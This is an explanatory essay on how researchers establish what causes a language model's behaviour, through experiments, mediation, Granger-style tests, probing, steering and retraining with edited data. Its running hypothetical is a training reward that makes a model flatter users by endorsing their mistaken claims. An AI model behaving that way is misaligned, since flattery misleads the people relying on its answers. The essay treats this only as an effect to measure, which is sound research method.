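# How to establish what causes a model's behaviour: experiments, mediation analysis and the limits of prediction and time order

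## What it means for training to cause a behaviour

Causal attribution in machine learning is the attempt to establish which features of a model's training, inputs or internal structure produce its behaviour. It usually starts from weaker evidence. For example, a developer notices that a chatbot began to flatter its users shortly after a change in its training, or that the amount of a certain kind of text in the training data predicts how often a model gives a certain answer. Neither observation settles the causal question, which is whether the model would have behaved differently if its training had been different. Most of the vocabulary for answering that question comes from statistics, where researchers developed it for problems such as measuring the effects of medical treatments.

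A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward function is often another model, fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, from a starting model to a final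 one, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step of the run. Every run involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and the seed is the number that fixes them. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights and sometimes different behaviour, so a difference between two models may not come from anything the developer changed.

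### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Take a developer who adds a new reward to the reinforcement-learning stage and wants to know whether it makes the model flatter people. Let X be 1 for a run with the new reward and 0 for a run without it, and let Y be the flattery that a test finds in the final model, say the share of test questions on which the model endorses a user's mistaken claim. The potential outcome Y(1) is the value Y would take if the run used the new reward, and Y(0) is the value it would take if the run did not. Both belong to every run, whichever reward the developer in fact chose, and the effect of the reward on that run is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923, and in 1974 Donald Rubin proposed it as a language for causal questions. Since a run shows only one of its two potential outcomes, researchers usually aim at a mean over many runs, the average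 treatment effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The average effect of a training choice is vague until the developer specifies the alternative. Pretraining data is a mixture whose proportions add up to one, so leaving out the forum posts means either a shorter run or more of something else, and adding code may have a different effect from adding novels. The average also has to be taken over training runs with different seeds. Testing one model trained with the new reward and one trained without it on ten thousand prompts compares those two models precisely, but it covers only one pair of runs, and a different seed might have reversed the result.

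Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that much of what developers want to know is how a system's behaviour will change if they change one component. They go through the development process and identify in each case a context, a choice that acts as the treatment, and an outcome. In pretraining, the choice is the mixture of sources or a filter. For instance, a filter against toxic text may disproportionately remove text in dialect, and the effect of that removal on the finished model is a causal question. When people compare responses, the treatment is the pair of responses they see and the outcome is their preference. Choosing which model should answer a query has the same structure, as does choosing the wording of a prompt. Forecasting a final benchmark score from an early checkpoint does not have this structure, because a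 forecast can be accurate without anyone knowing what would change the score.

### Confounding and the do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(Y | X = 1) is the distribution of behaviour among runs that happened to use the new reward. P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the distribution that would result if someone imposed the new reward on every run, regardless of what would otherwise have determined each run's reward. Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an intervention.

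The two distributions differ when there is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose half of a team's 100 past runs included a new batch of conversation data. The team used the new reward in 40 of those 50 runs, but in only 10 of the 50 runs without the new data. Suppose also that 60% of runs with the new data produce a flattering model and 20% of runs without it do, whichever reward the run used. Then 26 of the 50 runs with the new reward produce a flattering model (52%), compared with 14 of the 50 runs with the old one (28%). The reward therefore predicts flattery even though it has no effect on it.

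If the team recorded which runs had the new data, it can repair the comparison. Writing Z for the data, the adjustment formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

which compares rewards within each kind of run and then weights the kinds by how common they are. Here it gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for either reward, and so an effect of zero. But if the team had always introduced the reward and the data together, there would be no runs with the new reward and the old data, and one of the terms in the formula would have no value. A thousand more runs of the same two kinds would leave the team exactly where it was.

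The formula also assumes that Z is the only thing that influences both the choice of reward and the outcome. This assumption would fail if, for example, the team tried the new reward mainly on larger models and larger models flatter more. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) analyses this arrangement of three variables and points out that the assumption has no testable implications, so no pattern in the recorded X, Y and Z could confirm or refute it. A condition that must hold for the data to determine the effect is called an identification assumption. Every method for establishing causes needs some, and the methods differ mainly in which ones they need and how believable those are. When a coin toss decides which runs get the new reward, neither the data nor the size of the model can influence the choice, so P(Y | X) and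 P(Y | do(X)) are equal. Developers control their own training and could in principle always randomise in this way, but they don't, mostly because of cost. As Frauen and colleagues note, retraining a model for every candidate data mixture is often infeasible, so developers fall back on small experiments, rules of thumb and old logs.

Frauen and colleagues separate identification from estimation, which means getting a reliable number out of finite data. Their examples show why identification has to come first. In one, a router (a program that assigns each user's query to one of several models) sends the harder queries to the larger model, so the larger model can look worse than the smaller one in the logs. Good records of the queries may make it possible to adjust for difficulty. In the other, the only measure of quality is an automated judge biased towards long answers, and there are no human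 ratings to check it against. Collecting more judgements then makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest is association, written P(y | x), which concerns how seeing one thing should change one's belief about another. For example, sales records alone can establish that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second level is intervention, written P(y | do(x)), which covers questions such as what would happen to sales if the shop doubled the price. Past records alone can't answer this, because whatever led the shop to raise prices before may also have affected demand. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern a single case whose outcome is already known. A counterfactual is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred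 under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. Answers at a higher level yield answers at the levels below, but not the reverse. Passive observation can't answer a question about intervention without further assumptions, however much data there is, and an experiment that gives average effects doesn't establish what would have happened in a particular case.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. The evidence is about activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. The table shows their interpretation of the three levels next to the matching questions about training.

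| Level | Question about training | What such evidence supports about refusal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do runs with the new reward produce more flattery? | A classifier can read from this layer's activations whether the model will refuse | Whether the model computes refusal there |
| Intervention | How much flattery results when developers impose the new reward? | Changing the activations here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works on new kinds of prompt |
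| Counterfactual | Would this particular model have flattered less if its run had used the old reward? | On this one prompt, a specific change in activations would have produced a refusal | Whether the same holds for any other prompt |

Interpretability papers often contain causal claims worded more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of causal claim in the wording with the level of the method behind it. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording was open to a stronger causal reading than the method justified. Typically, researchers change some activations, see the behaviour change, and write of "the circuit" for that behaviour, as if they had ruled out every other. About 12% of claims jumped two levels, for instance from "a classifier can extract this information" to "the model encodes it". These figures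 need some caution because language models did the labelling and agreed with one another only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 53.5% also falls to 47% if phrases that may be mere convention are not counted as overstatements. The study assessed only wording, so an overstated finding may still be correct.

The top level is the most disputable part of this scheme. Pearl observes that nobody can watch how patients who received a drug would have fared without it. But anyone with a network's weights can repeat its computation with the same prompt and random numbers, changing only one activation. That looks very much like the counterfactual itself. Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a counterfactual also needs a model of which background factors explain the observed case and stay fixed under the change, which replacing an activation doesn't supply. They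 list it as an open question when the two procedures agree. Their objection seems strongest against claims about concepts. Repeating the computation shows what this exact edit would have done, but "had the model not recognised the request as harmful" is a different supposition, and the edit may have changed much else. A training run can also be repeated, though this is expensive, and someone must again decide what to hold fixed. For example, using the same seed with a different dataset shuffles the examples into a different order.

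### Average effects, internal parts and single cases

"Why does the model do this?" can mean different things. It can be a question about the average effect of a training change, such as how much more flattery runs with a new reward produce than runs without it. Researchers can answer that directly by retraining under both conditions, and the answer can be sound even if nobody knows what happens inside the network. It can also be a question about which internal part carries the effect, for example whether the new reward works by altering a component that tracks what the user believes. To answer that, researchers try to divide the total effect into a share that passes through the component and a share that does not, which requires intervening on the component as well as on the training.

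The third request is to find what in a model's training was responsible for something it has already done, perhaps something harmful. Frauen and colleagues describe this as the central question of a safety audit and warn that the model's outputs may not be enough to answer it. Two reward functions can lead to identical behaviour throughout training but encourage very different behaviour in new situations, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which of them shaped the model.

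In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) calls predicting the result of an action the problem of "effects of causes", and finding the cause of a known outcome the problem of "causes of effects". He holds that they need different tools, because some counterfactual reasoning seems to him avoidable in the first but unavoidable in the second. Pearl uses the same mathematics for both, which Dawid thinks inappropriate. Whether or not they need different tools, the two problems require different information. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) explains that the average effect of a treatment depends only on the separate distributions of Y(1), the outcome with treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it, but whether the treatment made a difference in a given case depends on the two outcomes together.

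Suppose a perfect experiment finds that 60% of runs with the new reward end in a flattering model, compared with 40% of runs without it, an average effect of 20 percentage points. The reward may have turned 20% of runs from honest to flattering and left the rest unchanged. It could equally have turned 60% of runs flattering and the other 40% honest, changing the outcome of every run. The experiment gives the same two percentages either way. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates Pearl's levels in terms of potential outcomes, sorting causal questions by whether they need the separate distributions of outcomes with and without the cause, the joint distribution of the two, or information about an individual case. Estimating the probability that a cause was necessary for an outcome already observed takes more than the separate distributions.

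### Partial causes and causes in the prompt

None of these definitions requires a cause to be the only one or to be enough by itself. Suppose a model flatters on 40% of test questions when its pretraining included a certain set of advice columns and its later training used a new reward, and never flatters when either is missing. Adding the reward to a model that has read the columns raises flattery by 40 percentage points, and so does adding the columns to the pretraining of a model that will get the reward. Both are causes, though neither is enough alone. There is no good answer to what percentage of the flattery is due to each, because the two effects add up to 80 points when the total is only 40. An effect measured in one setting may also vanish in another, so a laboratory that tried the reward on a model without the columns would correctly report no effect on flattery.

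Redundancy leads to the opposite error. If either of two datasets would produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither is a cause. The same problem occurs inside networks. Joshi and colleagues stress that when changing a set of components changes the behaviour, changing those components is one sufficient way to control it. Other components may also control the behaviour, and it might persist without those components.

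A model's output depends on its weights and its prompt (and on chance, when tokens are drawn at random), and training affects the output only through the weights. Suppose a model refuses a request that contains the word "poison" but complies when the user writes "toxin" instead. Changing the word changed the answer while the weights stayed the same, so the word was a cause of the refusal. This experiment doesn't show why the model treats the word as it does. The reason might be the examples of refusal used for fine-tuning, the reward, or associations from pretraining, and only a comparison of models trained differently can provide evidence about which. Editing a finished model's weights can show that a behaviour depends on certain weights, but not which data or reward gave those weights their values.

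## What prediction and time order can show

During a training run, developers record many quantities at regular intervals, such as the loss (the model's average error in predicting tokens), the reward and the scores on short tests. Reading these records is far easier than repeating the run, so they are often the first evidence about what changed a model's behaviour. If a quantity changes shortly before the behaviour changes, it looks like a cause. The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a statistical test in 1969 for what statisticians call Granger causality.

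### Comparing two forecasts

If X and Y are two series of measurements with one value per step, X Granger-causes Y when earlier values of both predict Y(t) with smaller errors than earlier values of Y alone. The comparison with Y alone is needed because most series can be predicted from their own past. For example, flattery at step 5,000 is usually close to flattery at step 4,900, so anything that has risen along with flattery will correlate with the next value of flattery, even if it adds nothing to a forecast based on past flattery.

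In the usual version both forecasts are linear regressions on a fixed number of past values. Extra variables reduce the errors slightly in the data used to fit them, even when they are pure noise, so researchers apply an F-test to judge whether the reduction is bigger than chance would produce. Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, gives the statistic as

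F = [(RSS_red − RSS_full) / (p₂ − p₁)] / [RSS_full / (n − p₂)]

RSS is the sum of the squared forecast errors, and n is the number of data points. The reduced model ("red") uses only Y's past and has p₁ coefficients, while the full model ("full") adds X's past and has p₂. The numerator is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient, and the denominator is the error variance that remains. F is close to 1 on average when X's past doesn't help predict Y, so a much larger value is evidence that it does.

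Here is a case where the test gives a confident and misleading answer. Suppose the share of argumentative conversations in the training data varies at random from step to step, and let Z be its departure from the average. Z is white noise with variance 1, meaning that each value is independent of the others. The data affect an internal score X one step later and a flattery score Y two steps later, and each score has its own noise, u and e, with variance 0.25:

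X(t − 1) = Z(t − 2) + u

Y(t) = Z(t − 2) + e

The developer records X and Y but not Z. Earlier values of Y depend on earlier values of Z, which are unrelated to Z(t − 2), so Y's past doesn't help forecast Y(t), and the forecast error has the full variance of Y, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. But X(t − 1) is a noisy copy of Z(t − 2), the value of Z that affects Y(t). The covariance of X(t − 1) and Y(t) is 1 and the variance of X is 1.25, so the best linear forecast is 0.8 × X(t − 1). This forecast lowers the error variance by 1²/1.25 = 0.8, to 0.45. With 200 steps of data and one past value of each series, F is about 350, well above the threshold of 3.9 for the usual 5% level.

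Yet X has no effect on Y. The equation for Y contains Z and e but not X, so if the developer held X at zero throughout the run, flattery would not change. A longer record of X and Y would only make F larger, but a record of Z would help. A forecast that includes Z(t − 2) has an error variance of 0.25, and adding X leaves it at 0.25, because X helped predict Y only by providing information about Z.

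### Hidden causes, coarse records and constant causes

The false result in this example runs in only one direction, since X's past predicts Y but Y's past doesn't predict X. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) shows, under assumptions about the underlying causal graph, that a hidden common cause can produce this one-way pattern only if it takes longer to reach Y than to reach X. The paper therefore suggests discarding pairs of series that predict each other. A common cause that persists over time often produces such pairs, so the rule removes some false causes, but it also removes real ones that involve feedback. It would not remove X here, because Z reaches X after one step and Y after two. Such unequal delays seem likely in training, where a change of data may alter some internal component well before it alters anything a user would notice.

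Repeating the analysis in several training setups doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. If Z affects X and Y in the same way in every setup, X will predict Y equally well in all of them. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) makes this point and proposes using setups in which something has changed the link from X to Y. Under a linear model, its method can certify the link if an intervention changed it by a detectable amount in at least one setup but fewer than half of them. The analyst doesn't need to know which setups those were.

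Coarse records can also hide a real effect or its direction. Suppose X causes Y, with Y(t) = X(t − 1) + e, and X is white noise. If the developer saves measurements only at every second step, the record never contains the value of X that produced a given Y, and the test finds nothing. If the developer instead stores averages over a hundred steps, X and Y rise in the same entry, so the record no longer shows which came first. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016), which concerns recordings of brain activity, notes that only a stronger version of Granger causality reliably persists when the record is thinned. That version is a poor guide to direction because it can't in general distinguish one series leading the other from both moving together.

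The test also misses any cause that never varies. If every batch of training data contains 2% advice columns, that share can't improve a forecast, because both regressions already have a constant term. The same is true of a reward function that stays fixed for the whole run. This is a serious gap, because developers most often want to know about the composition of the data and the choice of reward, and they commonly hold both fixed within a run.

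### When the test becomes causal

The result can be read causally if several assumptions hold. The *Salesforce CausalAI Library* (2023), a software package for causal analysis, lists linear relationships, a mean and covariances that are stable over time, and no hidden confounders. It also restricts the test to series in which no variable affects another within the same time step. Training runs violate the stability condition because loss falls and developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) as the run proceeds. Two scores that both drift upwards for separate reasons can also seem to predict each other, so analysts often use changes from step to step instead of levels.

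Adedayo's re-examination uses causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect, plus the probabilities that go with them. It compares two versions of the test. The pairwise version considers only X and Y, and the conditional version also includes the past of every other recorded variable. Three arrangements of variables show how they differ:

- In a chain, A affects B and B affects C. The pairwise test links A directly to C, while the conditional test correctly finds that A adds nothing once B is known.
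- In a fork, B affects both A and C. The pairwise test again links A to C, and the conditional test again removes the link.
- In a collider, A and C are unrelated but both affect B. Here the pairwise test is correct, and conditioning on B creates a false link. If difficult data and a high learning rate each raise the loss, then among moments with equally high loss, those with easy data will tend to have a high learning rate.

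Adedayo therefore accepts a link only if it passes versions of both tests. This rule removes all three kinds of false link if the analyst has recorded the variables that cause them. The assumption that the record includes every common cause of the variables in it is called causal sufficiency. Adedayo meets it by assuming that one of the series summarises everything else in the world. In the worked example, if Z is not recorded, X passes both tests and the rule accepts it.

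*Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) describes causal sufficiency as the assumption that lets a statement about prediction support a statement about mechanisms. It adds that an unrecorded mediator, a variable through which X affects Y, does no comparable harm, because X is still a cause of Y, though an indirect one. Even with causal sufficiency, concluding from a failed test that X does not cause Y requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects never cancel exactly. If a reward increased flattery by one route and reduced it equally by another, knowing the reward would not improve the forecast of flattery.

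Causal sufficiency, the assumption that all common causes of the measured variables are themselves measured, is hard to believe for training runs. Almost everything a network learns depends on the same weights, data order and learning rate, so two internal quantities nearly always have common causes, and many of these are not logged.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

A more demanding use of time order is to forecast, for each training run, when the model will acquire an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) does this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains the name "Petrova Lindqvist" and later "Petrova" again, a model with this ability predicts "Lindqvist", even if the name never occurred in its training data.

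Induction is continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. It depends on attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a text might contain "Petrova" followed by "Lindqvist", and later "Petrova" again. A previous-token head, in an early layer, adds to each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Lindqvist" also contains information about "Petrova". At the second "Petrova", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find "Lindqvist" and copy it as the next token. Because the induction head relies on the previous-token head, the formation of a previous-token head is a plausible early sign that induction will develop.

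Howe trained 30 small networks with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. Induction counted as present once a network's advantage on repeated material reached a fixed level in two successive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Ranking the runs by when the previous-token head formed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by when induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement. The head formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when induction was already starting to appear.

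An alarm set to go off at step 5,000 of every run would also have preceded induction in all 30 cases, but it would not have shown whether induction was going to develop. Howe therefore added 15 blocked control runs, in which the ability could not develop. Ten used the same language without repetition, so induction would not have improved the model's predictions. Five used single-layer networks, in which no head can use the output of an earlier one. The alarm being tested did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

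These controls were too easy. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but it didn't, because the current token was enough to predict the next one in this language. Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. The head formed in all ten blocked runs with this language, and the alarm was wrong every time.

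The revised rule raises an alarm only if, at the same test, the previous-token head has formed and the model already shows a slight advantage on repeated text. That advantage was unreliable alone, giving temporary false alarms in two of ten runs where induction did later appear. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten trap controls or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten runs of the trap language where induction could develop, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe calls the false-alarm rate certified, which seems too strong for samples of this size. No false alarms in ten runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as about 26%.

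The trap language shows that the previous-token head is not sufficient for induction. The correlation of 0.977 doesn't show whether it is necessary, because a fortunate set of initial weights might speed up everything a network learns, including the precursor and induction. In a further set of runs, Howe found that halving the learning rate lengthened the gap between the alarm and induction 2.27 times, and halving the batch size (the number of examples per update) lengthened it 2.35 times. Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to induction. The learning rate acts much like Z in the worked example, setting the pace of both events. Knowledge of how the heads work, rather than the correlation, gives good reason to think that induction heads use previous-token heads. Experiments that alter the heads during training test this more directly.

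Howe's results on public models also show how widely spaced checkpoints obscure timing. In one model from the OLMo-2 family, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens of training, but induction was absent until some point between then and 21 billion tokens. The order is clear, but the delay could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 billion tokens. In five versions of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, induction appeared at the same point, around 2.1 billion tokens. These versions shared the same batch settings and each configuration was run only once, so they can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds.

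The study is a single-author preprint on one ability in small networks. Its strongest feature is that Howe fixed the rules before testing them on new settings. The original rule, which forecast induction within a window of 300 steps, was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different language. Howe recorded the rules in his own public code repository, without a third party. The trap language also shows how much an alarm's apparent reliability depends on which controls its designer thinks of.

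### A readable variable may do nothing when changed

Layer order can stand in for time order. *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, an entry in an online guide to methods for testing claims about mechanisms, describes Granger-style tests that treat activations in earlier layers as the past of those in later layers. It recommends these tests as a way to find candidate connections with few resources, which researchers must then check by intervening on the model.

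A probe is a small classifier trained to read a variable from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations predict the variable, but the model may not use the variable, and changing the activations along the direction the probe found may not change the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The tasks were simple contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or with a learned expectation that favoured the wrong answer.

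From the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes scored at least 0.98 on new examples at every model size, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xun then steered each model by adding a vector of fixed length to its activations as it ran. The vector pointed along the probe's direction, and Xun compared its effect on the model's preference for the right answer with the effects of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no detectable effect, meaning that the result was within two standard deviations of what random vectors produced. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 results outside that range. Of the five that fell outside it, four made the right answer less likely, all within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth made it more likely, in the largest model at step 8,000, but the effect had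 gone by step 16,000.

Xun concludes that later parts of the network increasingly ignore the variable as training proceeds. The null results don't establish that, for several reasons.

Many of the early models could not do the task. At steps 1,000 and 2,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers scored 0.524 and 0.512, barely better than guessing. Steering can't show whether a model will later use a variable that it hasn't yet learned to turn into an answer. The probes' success at that stage may partly reflect features of the prompts that are easy to read from almost any network.

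The models did much better at later checkpoints, where the size of the edit matters. The largest effect on the grid was 0.016 in units of the answer score, while the typical effect of a random vector in a single test was 0.029 and 0.033 for the two largest models. A moderate influence could be lost in that noise. The edit also had length 1 throughout, while the natural variation along the probe's direction in the largest model grew from 0.038 to 2.16. The edit was therefore about 26 times the natural variation at the start of training and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that the effect remained flat when the strength of the edit varied, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

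The probe's direction may also be the wrong one to intervene on. A probe finds whichever direction best separates its training examples, but the model may read the same variable from another direction, at another layer, or from a combination of activations that no single direction captures. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* gives an example from small networks trained on strings of brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network must track which one was opened last. Deleting low-dimensional parts of the activations had comparatively little effect, but preventing the network from attending to the position of the last open bracket sharply reduced its accuracy on long-distance matches. A researcher who tried only the deletions might have concluded that the network hardly used the information.

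Finally, redundancy can hide a cause here too, if the model encodes the variable in several places. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, counts this among the predictable biases of intervention-based interpretability methods. Xun acknowledges part of this, describing the null result as a test of the assumption that a good direction for reading is also a good direction for writing, not as proof that steering is impossible. The evidence is useful on that narrower point, because anyone who plans to control a model through a probe's direction needs to test whether the control works.

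The claim in Xun's subtitle, that representations become readable before they become causal, is harder to defend, because no model showed a lasting positive effect, so there is no point in training at which any of these directions became causal. Like Howe's, the study is a single-author preprint. Repeating it on two sizes of OLMo-2 gave weaker results in the same direction. Xun also found that one widely copied set of Pythia checkpoints contained identical weights under different step numbers, which would have made part of the time axis meaningless, and replaced it before the analysis.

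### Removing the information instead

Well before these studies, researchers had noticed that being able to read a variable from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations to see whether the model performs worse. They studied grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, in BERT, an early language model from Google.

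The researchers first train a linear probe to detect the property in the model's activations. They delete the directions the probe relies on, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measure how well the model predicts words. Because any damage to the activations might make these predictions worse, they also delete an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table gives Elazar and colleagues' results for text in which the model could see the words it had to predict. Its accuracy on this text was about 94% before any deletion.

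| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

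The probes could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, but deleting that information did no harm. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing them had the largest effect. Across the six properties, there was almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, although six properties are too few to show whether the two are related in general.

Some of the large effects were partly due to damage from the method. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, the random deletions did more damage than the targeted ones in two of them. They then tried more precise methods. One, mean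 projection, deletes a single direction per label, so removing grammatical relations took only 41 deletions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after 41 random deletions. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the estimated loss from removing them falls from 87 percentage points to about 15 with mean projection, and to 7 with a second precise method.

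Deletion can also remove too little. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting features relevant to the judgement, or even the correct answer itself, hardly affected accuracy. A model can hardly answer correctly without information about the answer, so the most likely explanation is that enough of it remained elsewhere in the activations. The finding casts doubt on null results from amnesic probing in general, including the one for phrase boundaries. For that result, Elazar and colleagues suggest only that the model may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer than the one they edited.

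### When prediction is enough

In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found that they could predict how a network would behave on new kinds of input just by observing its attention patterns. They dispute the view, taken above, that prediction is a weak substitute for causal knowledge, and challenge the belief that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group, gives a fuller account.

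Researchers trained 270 small networks to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. A network could check whether there were as many opening as closing brackets, or whether the brackets were properly nested. Strings such as ")(" distinguish the rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong, and the researchers kept all such strings out of training. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, so this accuracy did not show which rule a network had learned.

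In some networks, certain attention heads distinguished the positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones, which a check for nesting requires. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. The number of layers was a confounder, since one-layer networks never had these heads and never learned the nesting rule, but the association also held among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks taken separately.

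Li and colleagues then disabled the patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. In networks where the relevant heads always attended more to the violations, performance on the new strings fell, as expected if the heads helped to apply the rule. But performance improved in networks with a more common type of head, whose preference depended on how the string ended, which showed that these heads had been interfering with the rule whose presence they predicted. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

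An accurate indicator of which rule a network will follow can help someone decide whether to trust it with unusual inputs, even if the indicator plays no part in applying the rule. Whether it plays a part matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the network. A developer who wanted more reliable nesting and strengthened the more common heads because of the correlation could well make the network worse.

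Li and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual causal test. Disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings. An experimenter who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Applying the result of an intervention to new inputs therefore requires a further assumption, as it does for a correlation.

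Relying on prediction is most justified when the models being observed come from the same process as those that supplied the correlation. Li and colleagues had hundreds of small networks and knew both possible rules in advance, but the developer of a large model may have one run and no list of the rules it might have learned. The correlation may also no longer hold when the training method changes. Howe tested this on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins, much later, to answer new ones correctly. In ordinary runs, the overall size of the weights could be used to predict the change in advance. When Howe intervened to control the size of the weights, the median warning time fell to zero. A forecast that combined several signals had given 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, but it also failed because the intervention disrupted the signals that had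 kept its false alarms down.

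## Changing pretraining data and retraining

Changing the data and retraining rules out the hidden common causes that can make a forecast misleading, but it requires extra training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduce the amount of extra training by returning to an early checkpoint, changing the documents that came next, and repeating only a short stretch of the run.

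### Repeating a stretch of training with different documents

The method requires a model whose developers have released its checkpoints, its pretraining data in the original order, and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) at each checkpoint. That state includes running averages from recent steps, which affect the next adjustments. A researcher who restarted without it would change the training in a way that has nothing to do with the data. The procedure has five steps:

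1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint. In a study of learning, these could be the questions it first answered correctly there.
2. Search the documents used just before that checkpoint for those that should matter if the hypothesis is true.
3. Edit or replace those documents, and leave all the others in their original order.
4. Load the previous checkpoint with its optimiser state, and train on the edited data with the original learning rates.
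5. Compare the new checkpoint with one trained on the original data, using the same test items.

Nadkarni and colleagues first used this method to test whether a model learns a fact because documents mention its two terms together. Earlier studies had found that models do better on facts whose terms often appear together in the pretraining data, but that correlation may be confounded.

The experiments used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and facts from ParaRel, a collection of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". A fact counted as learned at a checkpoint if the model ranked the right answer first there, had not done so at any earlier checkpoint, and still got it right at a much later one. The researchers repeated two stretches of training for each model, each 500 steps long for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. They did five runs per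 condition.

The milder edit replaced every document that mentioned both terms of a target fact with an unrelated document, nearly always of the same length. This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents and lowered accuracy on the target facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of question. Recent documents that mention both terms therefore help a model learn a fact, but other things help too. The starting checkpoint already contained whatever the model had learned from earlier documents, and the model may also connect two terms through a third that appears with each of them. The matching was also rough, because a document can mention Greece and Athens without making clear that Athens is the capital of Greece.

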